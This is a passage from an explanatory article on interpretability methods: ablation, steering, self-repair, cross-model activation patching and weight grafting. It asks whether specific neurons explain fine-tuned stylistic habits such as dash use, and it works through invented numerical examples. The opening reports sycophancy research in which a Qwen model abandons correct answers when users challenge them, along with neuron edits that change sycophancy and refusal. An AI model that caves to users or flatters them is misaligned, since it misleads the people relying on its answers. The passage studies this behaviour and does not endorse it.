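A second experiment tested sycophancy, a tuned behaviour but not a stylistic one. The much smaller Qwen3.5-2B answered 30 questions correctly, then gave in 11 times when the user challenged each answer. With 20 neurons switched off, it never gave in. But switching off ten of those neurons also stopped the model from correcting false claims in users' questions, which it had previously done for 52 per cent of 200 prompts. Doubling the activations of ten neurons raised that rate to 88 per cent.

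In one example, switching off ten neurons changed how the model opened its reply, but it still gave the correct fact. When a user suggested that the capital of France was London, the normal model said no and gave the right answer. With the ten neurons off, it began "Yes, that is correct", then explained that London is the capital of the United Kingdom and that the capital of France is Paris. A stock opening such as "Great question!" might be just as easy to change without affecting the rest of an answer, though Liu and colleagues didn't test one.

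They tried eight behaviours on Qwen3-4B, and switching off neurons affected only refusal and sycophancy. The other six included choice of language, code and mathematics. They suggest that small groups of neurons control a behaviour when tuning works against a tendency of the base model. If that is right, a model whose tuning suppressed dashes would be a better place to look for dash neurons than one whose tuning amplified an existing tendency. The suggestion rests on only two positive cases, so it is far from established.

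Liu and colleagues also compared the weights of Qwen2.5-7B before and after tuning. Every change above their threshold was in the attention weights, and none involved the 50 neurons they had identified. This supports the idea that tuning makes new use of existing neurons, although changes to the MLP weights could have fallen below the threshold.

They acknowledge that the method suits behaviours that depend on a choice between two kinds of first token. Stock openings fit that description well, but the "not X but Y" construction fits it badly. Dashes might fit if the experimenter treats each possible dash as a choice between a dash and a comma.

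### How hard one neuron can push

Doubling the sycophancy neurons' activations improved the model's corrections, but multiplying them by five made its text less coherent. Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, tried to predict how far an experimenter can change one neuron's activation before the text becomes incoherent.

Let r be the residual stream, v the neuron's output vector and t the extra activation. The stream becomes r + t × v. Later layers normalise the stream before using it, so its direction matters more than its length. Liu measures how closely the new stream lines up with the output vector:

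g = t × (length of v) / (length of r)

alignment = g / √(1 + g²)

The second formula assumes that r and v start at right angles, which was nearly true for most of the neurons in the study. An alignment of 0 means the neuron has not changed the stream's direction. As the alignment approaches 1, the stream points almost entirely in the direction of the output vector.

The behaviour changes at one alignment, the *trigger*, and the text collapses into repetition or nonsense at another, the *ceiling*. The neuron can control the behaviour only if the trigger is reached before the ceiling, and the range between them is the *control window*. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B made the model multiply numbers it was supposed to add. The trigger was at an alignment of about 0.3, and the ceiling was near 0.84.

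The formula helps explain why a fixed push can give misleading results. Suppose the residual stream has a length of 50 and the neuron's output vector has a length of 0.5. The trigger is then at t = 31 and the ceiling at t = 155. A second neuron with the same thresholds but an output vector of length 2 reaches them at about t = 8 and t = 39. Pushing both by 50 changes the behaviour cleanly with the first neuron but ruins the text with the second, so an experimenter might wrongly conclude that the second neuron can't control anything.

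Liu tested random neurons in several models. In five Qwen and Llama models, the text collapsed when the neuron's added contribution reached, on average, about 1.4 to 1.7 times the length of the residual stream vector. Gemma 3 collapsed at only 0.31 times, which leaves much less room for this kind of control. It also normalises each MLP layer's output before adding it to the stream, which limits how far a single neuron's activation can push the stream.

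The account works better for choosing how hard to push a neuron than for predicting which neurons will work. Liu predicted whether each of 15 new neurons would have a control window and was right about 11. Guessing that all 15 had one would have been right about 10. Liu also concedes that the basic rule, that control is possible when the behaviour changes before the text collapses, is close to a definition. The ceiling can be estimated from the weights and one run of the model, but the trigger has to be found by experiment.

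Liu's study didn't test a stylistic habit. In the nearest case, a neuron in Qwen3.5-2B made the model answer every simple sum with "mathematically impossible". Liu also reports that changing a single neuron's activation can affect whether some tuned models refuse requests.

A neuron that changes a model's behavior when its activation is pushed far from normal may have little effect at its normal activation. Liu ranked 61 neurons by how much a small change in each would affect the choice between addition and multiplication, and the neuron that switched the operation under a strong push came last. The strong push shows that the neuron can change the operation, but not that the model normally uses it to choose one.

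Smaller changes to activations tend to have more gradual effects. Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, shifted the activations of random neurons while models answered factual questions. Within two units of the normal activation, the probability of the right answer changed almost linearly for 95 per cent of the neurons tested in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 65 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B. Most neurons had little effect individually. In Llama 2 7B, the researchers saw significant changes only when they shifted more than 1,000 random neurons together.

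A dash habit may behave more like this than like the switch from addition to multiplication, because the dash rate can rise gradually. An experimenter could increase the push in small steps and record the dash rate and text quality at each one. Liu detects collapse mainly by counting distinct pairs of adjacent words. That check would catch a model that repeats one phrase full of dashes, but it could miss prose that becomes clumsy but not repetitive.

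### One neuron or one direction

If no single neuron accounts for the dashes, many neurons may be pushing the residual stream in the same direction. Suppose 200 neurons each add 0.006 to the dash's logit. Together they add 1.2, the same as the single neuron in the first example. Switching off any one of them lowers the dash's probability from 10 per cent to about 9.95 per cent, a change almost impossible to detect by counting dashes. Removing the combined contribution of all 200 lowers the probability to 3.2 per cent.

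To look for such a direction, an experimenter can average the residual stream at positions just before a dash, do the same for positions just before a comma, and subtract the second average from the first. Scaling the result to length 1 gives a direction d. The experimenter can add a multiple of d to the stream to encourage dashes, or remove the stream's component along d:

new stream = x − (x · d) × d

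Here x is the original stream. The strength of a push along a direction also has to be chosen carefully. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) note in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* that a small push may do nothing and a large one can irreparably damage the model's performance.

Because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts, Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) instead edited directions found by an autoencoder, which shifted Llama 3 8B's default language from English towards Hindi or Spanish. They call these directions "language neurons", so a claim that a "neuron" controls a habit may refer to a direction rather than a single neuron.

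The two kinds of test can give very different results, as Liu and colleagues found when they studied language choice in Qwen3-4B. When they switched off 200 neurons that responded differently to English and Chinese prompts, the model never switched to Chinese. When they instead added a direction that favours Chinese tokens, it switched from English to Chinese on 99.1 per cent of 580 prompts. The direction worked in only three of the 19 models they tried.

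In the later study, however, Liu found one neuron in the same model, Qwen3-4B, that switched the output language on all 12 test prompts when pushed hard enough. The results are compatible because switching neurons off tests whether the model needs them, while a strong push tests whether a neuron's output vector can change the language. Pushing a neuron with output vector v adds t × v to the residual stream, which is the same operation as steering along the direction v. In ordinary text, other neurons might supply most of the stream's component along v. An experimenter who finds that pushing one neuron produces dashes should therefore measure how much of that component disappears when the neuron is switched off from its normal activation.

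## What an intervention proves and what it does not

Suppose an experimenter switches off twelve neurons in a fine-tuned model and the model writes a third fewer dashes, while switching off twelve random neurons makes no difference. The chosen neurons evidently affect how often the model writes dashes, but the experiment doesn't show that the model needs all twelve, that no other neurons could have the same effect, or that fine-tuning gave these neurons their role.

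### Testing every subset of a group

Goodfire published an experiment of this kind on a factual question. Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". When the researchers removed a group of 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" fell to 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left that probability at 0.91.

Yavuz asked how much of such a group is necessary, using groups of 12 neurons in smaller models. Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all. These were base models answering factual questions, so the results don't cover style or fine-tuning.

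In the first experiment, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options. Yavuz measured the margin, which is the right option's logit minus the wrong one's. He selected 12 neurons mainly by how much the margin fell when each was set to zero. Zeroing all 12 typically cut the margin by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons hardly changed it. The effect of zeroing several of the 12 together was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. Zeroing the same 12 neurons cut the margin by 24 per cent on ten new questions.

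Yavuz then replaced the 12 activations with the values the same neurons had on other questions about capitals, and the margin changed by about 1 per cent at most. The activations were nearly the same whatever the question, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical variation of only 0.12 between questions. The model relied on a steady signal from these neurons, but there was no evidence that the signal contained information about a particular capital.

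An experimenter who zeroes twelve supposed dash neurons could be misled in the same way, because the dash rate might fall only as a side effect of removing a signal that all the model's text depends on. However, a steady signal is harder to dismiss for style than for facts, because it can't determine whether the answer is Paris or Stockholm but could make dashes more likely everywhere. Mean ablation wouldn't reveal this effect, and neither would swapping in values from other texts, because both leave the signal in place. If fine-tuning strengthened the signal, swapping in the base model's values would test its effect.

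The second experiment used two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Yavuz patched 12 neurons with their activations from a one-step question, such as who the main character is. In three models with between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters, this made the intermediate answer ("Simba") more likely than the right one ("Scar") in 28 of 32 cases, while patching random neurons never did.

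The full group was rarely necessary. The smallest subset that could flip the answer had between one and eight neurons, depending on the question and the model. In many cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip it.

| Model | Questions flipped by the full group | Of these, flipped by separate subsets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 | 7 |

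Separate subsets were more common when the model was less confident in its original answer. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases with an original margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger one. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results, so this is only suggestive. If the same applies to punctuation, many different subsets could affect whether a model uses a dash, because the logits of a dash and a comma are often close.

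The groups had much less effect on other questions. Patching a group typically reduced the margin on its own question by 152 to 189 per cent, depending on the model. A reduction of more than 100 per cent flips the answer. On a different two-step question, patching the same neurons from that question's own first step reduced the margin by only 9 to 18 per cent. Rephrasing the original question barely changed which subsets worked best.

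This is unsurprising for facts, because neurons that help with *The Lion King* needn't help with the Eiffel Tower. But a habit of using dashes appears in essays on many topics, so a group of neurons that affects dashes on only one prompt could not explain it.

Some of the effect also came from disruption. When Yavuz patched in values from an unrelated two-step question, the margin still typically fell by 85 to 92 per cent. Unlike these, the intended values also raised the logit of the intermediate answer. An experimenter studying dashes should likewise check what the model writes in place of them. If it writes commas in otherwise similar sentences, the neurons probably affect punctuation. If the sentences become incoherent, the neurons may affect something more basic.

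These results don't rule out style neurons. Yavuz changed activations only at the last token of the prompt, while a stylistic habit develops over a whole answer. The selection method favoured neurons with strong individual effects, and each question had only one random comparison group. The results do show that a group of neurons can pass the usual test against random neurons without doing what the experimenter thinks it does. Testing every subset of such a group is practical if the experimenter measures the dash's logit on fixed passages, but generating 1,000 words for each subset would mean generating about four million words.

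### When other parts of the model compensate

Switching off a neuron can also understate its importance. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they disabled one part of a model, later parts often made up for much of the loss. Researchers call this *self-repair*.

Researchers tested a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind on 1,209 factual prompts and compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the answer's logit, with the rest of the model held fixed. The total effect is how much the logit changes when that output is replaced and the change carries through the later layers. On most prompts and in most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, since disabling a layer might also disrupt the layers after it.

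Disabling an attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more to the answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, also lowered it less. This compensation was strongest in the middle of the network, where the two changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

Compensation on that scale would make a dash neuron look much weaker. In the earlier example, switching off a neuron lowered the probability of a dash from 10 to 3.2 per cent. If later layers restored 70 per cent of the lost logit, the probability would fall only to about 7.2 per cent.

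That experiment disabled whole layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, disabled single attention heads on ordinary text and found self-repair in several model families. The repair was incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes later parts of the model overcompensated, so it predicted the next token better without the head.

Some of this repair came from normalisation, which enlarges the remaining logits when removing a head's output shortens the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

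Individual neurons also contributed to the repair. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a token's logit, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10 per cent of one head's direct effect in more than 40 per cent of the cases tested. The neurons responsible changed with the prompt. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to repair on more than 16 per cent of the tokens examined. An experimenter therefore can't count on finding the compensating neurons once and switching them off along with the head.

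Rushing and Nanda think ablation is still useful despite self-repair. A few parts of a model matter far more than the rest, so they usually still stand out even when self-repair greatly reduces their measured effect, though borderline parts can be misclassified. This is a good defence of using ablation to find candidates, but it gives less support to a claim that a neuron causes a third of a model's dashes, because self-repair distorts such figures. Rushing and Nanda suggest either avoiding zero ablation, which changes the length of the residual stream most, or holding the normalising factor fixed.

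Layers also partly cancel each other's output in an intact model. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the contributions of neighbouring layers in seven model families. In five of them, each layer tended to partly reverse the previous layer's contribution, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. In Llama 3.1 8B, this happened more often on numbers, dates and punctuation than on ordinary words, averaging 12.4 reversals on a line break and 7.6 on the word "sustainability".

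These figures describe how the model processes a punctuation mark already in the text. They don't show that the choice to write a dash, which happens one token earlier, is especially prone to reversal. But they are a reason for caution about inferring a neuron's effect from its output vector. A neuron can push the residual stream towards the dash token and the next layer can undo part of that push, so the experimenter has to measure the effect at the end of the network.

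A small effect from switching off one neuron is therefore poor evidence that the neuron doesn't matter. Switching off a group can reveal more, as it did with the six neurons that affect the word after "an".

### Several explanations can pass the same tests

Self-repair makes it hard to measure what one group of neurons does. Quite different groups may also explain the same behaviour equally well.

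Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, showed this in networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. They trained one with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 parts of the network that still gave every right answer with the rest removed. For each part, there were on average about 536 consistent accounts of which logical operations its neurons performed.

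The number of explanations rose steeply with network size, from a median of 38 with two neurons in each hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, though the decline levelled off after four tasks. Language models are much larger than these toy networks but also perform far more tasks, so it is unclear from these results whether they also have many explanations.

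Evidence from small language models suggests that a set of connections can seem both sufficient and necessary for a task without being the only explanation of how the model does it. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-2 works out which of two named people receives something in a sentence. They searched for a set of connections between attention heads and MLP layers that could do the task alone, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet each got every answer right. When the researchers removed either set and kept the rest of the model, accuracy fell to about 46 per cent, roughly what guessing would achieve.

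In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue that different sets of connections can still be versions of one mechanism. They ran 75 searches for the connections that five small models use to copy a token from earlier in a sequence. Searches on common tokens found different connections from searches on rare ones. But the connections found with one kind of token also helped the models copy other kinds. The connections found for most kinds recovered at least 99 per cent of performance in all but the smallest model.

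The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Chen and colleagues looked for sets with little overlap, so they show that alternatives exist. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated an ordinary search and found that the runs shared a useful core of connections. They recommend keeping the connections that appear in most runs, and an experimenter could do the same with dash neurons by repeating the search on different prompts.

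The choice of analysis can also affect the result. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tests whether evidence of this kind survives reasonable changes in method. It builds on earlier proposals to report results for every defensible way of handling the data. In a study of dashes, the researcher could report results under both zero and mean ablation and with several group sizes. A group that matters under only one combination would be a weak candidate.

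A group may also matter for many other tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that sets of components identified for different tasks largely contain the same MLP layers. This finding concerns whole layers, but it is another reason to also test dash neurons on an unrelated choice.

Méloux and colleagues also ask whether explanations need to be unique. For practical purposes, any explanation will do if it predicts the behaviour and lets people control it, so an engineer who wants fewer dashes can use whichever group works. That isn't enough to support a claim about what fine-tuning changed, because some groups that control dashes may behave identically in the base model. If a group adds the same thing to the residual stream in the base and tuned models on the same text, the difference between the models must arise elsewhere. Comparing the two models can therefore rule out explanations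 that would pass any test on the tuned model alone.

### Swapping activations between the base and tuned models

Cross-model patching makes this comparison by copying activations from one model into the other while both read the same text. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced the method in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) to study a reasoning task. They told models which object was in each of seven boxes and asked what was in one of them. The Llama-7B base model was right 66 per cent of the time, and two versions tuned on arithmetic were right 82 per cent.

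Researchers identified 72 attention heads that could, on their own, match the base model's performance on a task that involves retrieving an object's name. The same heads alone gave two models fine-tuned on arithmetic 88 to 89 per cent of their full performance. The researchers then ran a tuned model and the base model on the same prompt and copied the outputs of selected heads from the tuned model into the base model. When they copied the outputs of the heads that retrieve the object's name, the base model became as accurate as the tuned model.

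This result shows that the two models' activations can be compatible after tuning. It also supports the view that tuning often strengthens what the base model already has. But the experiment concerns attention heads and a reasoning task, and it mainly copied activations in one direction. To test a style neuron, the experimenter would copy neuron activations in both directions between the models.

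The experimenter gives the base model and the tuned model the same prompt. At each position, the experimenter records the candidate neurons' activations in the base model, writes those values into the tuned model, and lets the tuned model choose the next token. That token is added to the text both models are reading, and the process repeats. In a second run, the base model writes the text with values from the tuned model. Because both models always read identical text, a difference in their activations can't come from the wording. It could still come from the chat template, so the experimenter has to repeat the test without it.

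Copying a neuron's activation misses any change to its output vector. To include such changes, the experimenter can copy the neuron's whole contribution to the residual stream, which is its activation multiplied by its output vector.

Putting base values into the tuned model tests whether the neurons are necessary, meaning that the habit fades without what tuning did to them. Putting tuned values into the base model tests whether they are sufficient, meaning that this alone produces the habit. Dividing each effect by the difference between the two models gives two shares:

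share removed = (tuned − tuned with base values) / (tuned − base)

share transferred = (base with tuned values − base) / (tuned − base)

Here is an invented example, in dashes per 1,000 words:

| Condition | Dash rate |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5 |
| Tuned model | 6.0 |
| Tuned model with base values | 4.2 |
| Base model with tuned values | 0.9 |

The difference between the models is 5.5 dashes. Giving these neurons their base values in the tuned model removes 1.8 dashes, so the share removed is 1.8 / 5.5, or 33 per cent. Giving them their tuned values in the base model adds 0.4, so the share transferred is 0.4 / 5.5, or 7 per cent. The neurons contribute to the habit, but they account for too little of the difference to explain it.

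The share removed and the share transferred can differ because neurons work together. Suppose either of two groups can produce the whole habit alone. Removing one group's contribution leaves the habit intact, so the share removed is 0 per cent, but adding that contribution to the base model transfers 100 per cent of the habit. If the habit needs both groups, each group's share removed is 100 per cent and its share transferred is 0. An experimenter who ran only one of the tests could easily misread either case. The shares of several groups also needn't add up to 100 per cent.

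The shares also depend on the scale. When dashes are rare, adding a fixed amount to the dash's logit multiplies the dash rate instead of adding a fixed number of dashes. In the invented example, the tuned model's rate is 12 times the base model's. Giving the neurons their base values divides the tuned model's rate by about 1.4, and giving them their tuned values multiplies the base model's rate by 1.8. If the two formulas use logarithms of the rates, the share removed falls to 14 per cent and the share transferred rises to 24 per cent. Neither scale makes the neurons the main explanation, but the share transferred is the larger of the two only on the logarithmic scale. The experimenter should choose a scale before running the test, or report both.

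Both shares also become unreliable when the models differ little, so the test is useful only for a habit that fine-tuning has clearly strengthened. If the base model writes 0.5 dashes per 1,000 words and the tuned model writes 0.7, a random change of 0.1 moves either share by 50 percentage points.

The closest real result comes from the toxicity study by Yang and colleagues, in which patching reproduced 2.5 to 24 per cent of DPO's effect. This figure is a share transferred. Nobody seems to have published either share for a stylistic habit.

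Even if both shares were close to 100 per cent, they would show only which neurons the difference passes through, not which weights caused it.

### How much text the test needs

A share based on too little text can be mostly noise. Suppose the invented rates come from 50,000 words in each condition. The tuned model then writes 300 dashes normally and 210 with base values. If each dash occurred independently, the variance of each count would be about equal to the count itself, and the difference in standard errors would be:

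z = (300 − 210) / √(300 + 210) ≈ 4.0

This z is above the usual threshold for statistical significance, about 2, but it is calculated as if dashes occurred independently. They tend to cluster, with many in some essays and none in others. If the 50,000 words are 50 essays of 1,000 words, the average is 6 dashes per essay, and the variance would also be 6 if dashes occurred independently. If the true variance is 24, four times as large, every standard error doubles and z is halved.

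| Comparison | Number of dashes | z if independent | z with four times the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned model, without and with base values | 300 and 210 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Base model, with and without tuned values | 45 and 25 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

With that much clustering, the 95 per cent interval for the share removed runs from about 1 to 65 per cent, even if the difference between the two models is known exactly, so the experiment could hardly distinguish a trivial contribution from a major one. The interval for the share transferred runs from about −5 to 19 per cent, so it is unlikely that these neurons alone could produce most of the habit. The experimenter would need 200,000 words in each condition to bring the first comparison back to a z of 4.

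The experimenter has to estimate the amount of clustering from the data. They can draw whole essays at random from the sample, with replacement, recalculate the shares, and repeat this many times to see how much the shares vary. Yavuz did the equivalent with whole questions. Treating each word as a separate observation would make the result look far too precise.

Using the same prompts in every condition also reduces noise, because the experimenter can compare essays on the same topic. Adding up the dash's probabilities on a fixed text is even more precise because it avoids the randomness of sampling tokens, but it can't replace counting dashes in text the model generates.

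### Matching the evidence to the claim

Showing that a neuron explains what fine-tuning did takes much more evidence than showing that it can change the dash rate. Both claims need to be tested on prompts that weren't used to select the neuron, because neurons chosen for high scores on one set of prompts will usually score higher on those prompts than on others.

A single random group is a weak control because its effect might be unusually small. If the candidate group has a larger effect than each of 19 random groups of the same size, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 20. To get that probability below 1 in 100, the experimenter needs more than 99 random groups.

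The experimenter also needs matched groups of neurons from the same layers as the candidates, with activations of similar size. For cross-model patching, the matched neurons' activations should differ between the two models by about as much as the candidates' do. Otherwise the candidates could have a larger effect because patching changes them more. If the intervention removes 25 per cent of the dash habit when applied to a matched group and 33 per cent when applied to the candidates, there is little reason to call the candidates dash neurons.

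A dose-response test moves the activations part of the way from their tuned values to their base values:

new value = tuned value + s × (base value − tuned value)

The experimenter sets s to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and counts the dashes each time. A steady fall in the dash rate suggests that the neurons influence punctuation gradually. If the rate holds steady until s reaches 1 and then collapses, the experimenter should read the text closely, because the model may have started to malfunction. A sudden change doesn't prove a malfunction, since some neurons switch a behaviour on or off at a particular strength.

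The experimenter should check for side effects at the same settings. An edit can have unwanted effects on content, as Liu and colleagues found with their sycophancy neurons, so the experimenter can compare the facts in the answers and the model's accuracy on ordinary questions. They can test fluency by measuring prediction error on human text and asking readers to judge passages without knowing which condition produced them. Rates of commas, colons and semicolons show whether the effect is specific to dashes.

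Testing in other genres matters most for claims about the whole habit. A group of neurons could control dashes in essays but have no effect on them in emails, which would support a claim about essays only. The table lists the minimum evidence for each claim.

| Claim about a group of neurons | Main result needed | Controls and further tests |
|---|---|---|
| It responds to contexts where a dash is likely | Higher activation just before dashes than just before commas | Random neurons; fresh prompts |
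| Changing it changes the dash rate | A clear change when the experimenter overrides its activations | Random and matched groups; fresh prompts; dose response; content and fluency |
| The tuned model needs it for the habit | A large share removed | Random and matched groups; fresh prompts; other genres; dose response; content and fluency |
| It is enough to produce the habit | A large share transferred | Random and matched groups; fresh prompts; other genres; dose response; content and fluency |
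| It explains how fine-tuning raised the dash rate | Both shares large, on the plain and logarithmic scales | Random and matched groups; fresh prompts; other genres; dose response; content and fluency; tests with and without the chat template |
| It is the only group that explains the increase | Both shares large, and repeated searches find the same neurons | Everything needed to show that it explains the increase, plus a search for separate groups that do equally well |

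## Swapping weights between the base and tuned models

Copying a neuron's activation from the tuned model into the base model can add dashes even if fine-tuning never changed that neuron's weights, because the activation depends on every earlier layer. In that case, copying the neuron's weights would have no effect.

Copying part of the weight difference into the base model directly tests what fine-tuning changed. It is also simpler than running two models in sync, because the modified model can generate text by itself.

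### Grafting and its reverse

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, introduced this test under the name *grafting*. The experimenter makes a mask, which has a 1 for each weight to copy and a 0 for every other weight:

grafted model = base + mask × (tuned − base)

The reverse starts from the tuned model and puts base values back at the chosen places:

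restored model = tuned − mask × (tuned − base)

Suppose three weights are 0.20, −0.10 and 0.05 in the base model and 0.25, −0.10 and 0.02 in the tuned model. If the mask selects only the first weight, the grafted model has 0.25, −0.10 and 0.05, and the restored model has 0.20, −0.10 and 0.02.

Grafting tests whether the chosen changes are sufficient for the habit, and restoring tests whether they are necessary. The experimenter can calculate the shares transferred and removed as before, from the dash rates of the grafted and restored models. Restoring one set of weights produces the same model as grafting all the others. If grafting 0.1 per cent of the weights transfers the whole habit, but restoring them leaves it intact, the other 99.9 per cent can also produce it on their own.

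A mask that selects every weight turns the base model into the tuned one, so a successful graft is informative only if the mask is small and works better than other masks of the same size.

### Choosing the mask

Panigrahi and colleagues found that choosing the weights that changed most works poorly for small masks, so they learned the mask instead. They gave each weight a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of its change to include. Starting from a mask of the most-changed weights, they adjusted these numbers for 100 gradient steps to improve performance on the task, and kept the base and tuned weights fixed.

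The tests used RoBERTa-base, an older and much smaller model, tuned separately on 13 classification tasks such as judging sentiment. Grafting at most 0.01 per cent of the tuned weights, fewer than 8,500, into the base model recovered at least 95 per cent of the tuned model's accuracy in the main experiments. On one sentiment task, the grafted model scored 92.4 per cent and the tuned model 92.3.

The 95 per cent figure somewhat overstates the graft's effect because it includes accuracy that guessing would achieve. On a task with two possible answers, the grafted model scored 84.7 per cent and the tuned model 88.0, a ratio of 96 per cent. If the base model only guessed, it would score 50 per cent, and the graft transferred (84.7 − 50) / (88.0 − 50), or 91 per cent, of the improvement. The same problem would arise when measuring dash use if the experimenter did not subtract the base model's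 rate.

These results come from models tuned with plain gradient descent. When Panigrahi and colleagues used AdamW, an optimiser now common in language-model training, small grafts no longer worked well unless training also penalised changes to the weights. A model they tuned with AdamW on eight tasks at once did contain small grafts for each task, so the optimiser alone doesn't determine whether small grafts work. But an experimenter can't assume that a few thousand weights will account for a dash habit in an ordinary chat model.

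### Controls for a learned mask

A search for a mask can also create a behaviour that fine-tuning did not. Suppose tuning changed a million weights, each change raises or lowers the dash's logit by 0.00001 at random, and the effects add up. Together, the changes would typically move the logit by only about 0.01. But a mask that selects only the half-million increases would raise it by 5, enough to take the probability of a dash from 1 per cent to about 60 per cent. The grafted model would then have a severe dash habit that the tuned model lacks.

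Testing on new prompts would not reveal the error, because the selected weight changes do make dashes more likely. A better control is to learn a second mask in the same way from a weight difference that didn't produce the habit, such as one from training on text without dashes. If the second mask adds as many dashes as the first, the first result is only weak evidence about fine-tuning.

The experimenter can also check whether the grafted model matches the tuned model on individual inputs. On the sentiment task, the two models gave the same answer 95.3 per cent of the time. Two models with their accuracies would agree only about 86 per cent of the time if their errors were independent. Some sentences are hard for any model, which makes errors coincide, so the extra agreement is modest support for the graft. For dashes, the equivalent check is whether the grafted model tends to use them in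 the same places as the tuned model.

Random masks are also a necessary control, but a random mask of equal size is usually a weak one. Suppose a mask selects 8,000 weights that each changed by 0.001, while most weights changed by 0.0001. The norm of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so it is about 0.089 for the selected weights and about 0.0089 for 8,000 random ones. The random mask could fail just because its change is a tenth as large. To match the norm, the experimenter can draw the random weights from those that changed by similar amounts, preferably in the same matrices.

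Panigrahi and colleagues compared their learned masks with random masks and with masks of the most-changed weights. A mask of the most-changed weights has the largest norm possible for its size, yet the learned masks did much better at small sizes. The size of the change therefore can't explain the learned masks' success.

### Copying one neuron's weights

The weights a learned mask selects can be scattered across the whole network, so a successful mask doesn't identify a neuron. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead copies all of one neuron's weights (its gate, up and output vectors). For an attention head, it copies only the query and output weights, because in many recent models several heads share key and value weights.

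The study examined how three Llama base models and their tuned versions follow formatting instructions. The six tasks included avoiding commas, adding a title, putting the answer in quotation marks and writing in capital letters. A program can check whether the model obeyed each instruction.

Sun and colleagues considered generated text too unstable a measure for locating components, and the prediction of a single token too narrow, so they used an internal measure. They ran the tuned model on prompts with and without the instruction and averaged the difference in the residual stream at one position in one layer. This gave a direction associated with following the instruction. They chose the layer where adding the direction to the base model did most to make it obey. They then copied one component's weights into the base model and measured how much closer the residual stream came to that direction:

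score = (patched similarity − base similarity) / (tuned similarity − base similarity)

A component that closes the whole gap between the two models scores 1, and one that has no effect scores 0.

Testing every neuron this way took about 25 hours for the 3-billion-parameter model and 20 days for the 13-billion-parameter one. A gradient estimate took less than half a minute. It works like the gradient scores for activations, but multiplies each weight's change by the gradient of the similarity and sums the products for each component. The estimate and the full test shared 80 per cent of their top 1,000 neurons in the smallest model but only 49 per cent in the largest, so the estimate is better for finding candidates than for rejecting them.

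The weight and activation tests identified different parts of the model. On the capital-letters task, copying activations mainly picked out attention heads in the middle layers, while copying weights picked out neurons in early layers. Disabling a few of those heads sharply reduced the tuned model's success, but restoring them in the base model helped little. The early neurons mattered in both tests. Sun and colleagues suggest that these neurons start a signal that the heads later collect and pass on.

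No single neuron accounted for the behaviour. Disabling a fairly small set of early neurons could make the behaviour collapse suddenly. The test of whether neurons transfer between tasks, however, copied 2,000 neurons at a time, and the copied neurons usually helped most on the task used to select them.

Within each neuron, the gate and up vectors mattered more than the output vector. Ranking neurons by either the gate or the up vectors alone recovered much of the full ranking, while the ranking by output vectors was much weaker. This suggests that tuning mainly changed when the neurons are active rather than what they add to the residual stream. It also fits the earlier evidence that fine-tuning reuses existing neurons.

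On average, tuning also changed the MLP weights, especially the gate weights, more than the attention weights. That conflicts with Liu and colleagues' finding that every weight change above their threshold in Qwen2.5-7B was in the attention layers. But the two studies used different models and measures, and a large average change doesn't show that the weights matter for any particular behaviour.

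The comparison between neurons and heads isn't quite fair, because the test copied all of a neuron's weights but not a head's key or value weights, so it would miss any changes tuning made to those. Sun and colleagues chose the six tasks because the others in the benchmark didn't produce a reliable direction, so the results may not apply to behaviours that are harder to summarise as a direction.

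The comma task comes closest to a stylistic habit, but in it the model avoids commas because it was instructed to. A habit appears without an instruction, so researchers can't compare prompts with and without one.

### Few changed weights, but many neurons

Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning leaves most weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning changes most of them, so reinforcement learning might seem to narrow the search. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (Balashov, 2025) reports that 70 to 95 per cent of weights stay the same after reinforcement learning, compared with 5 to 15 per cent after supervised fine-tuning. It adds little to their finding because it covers many of the same public models and misnames some of the training algorithms.

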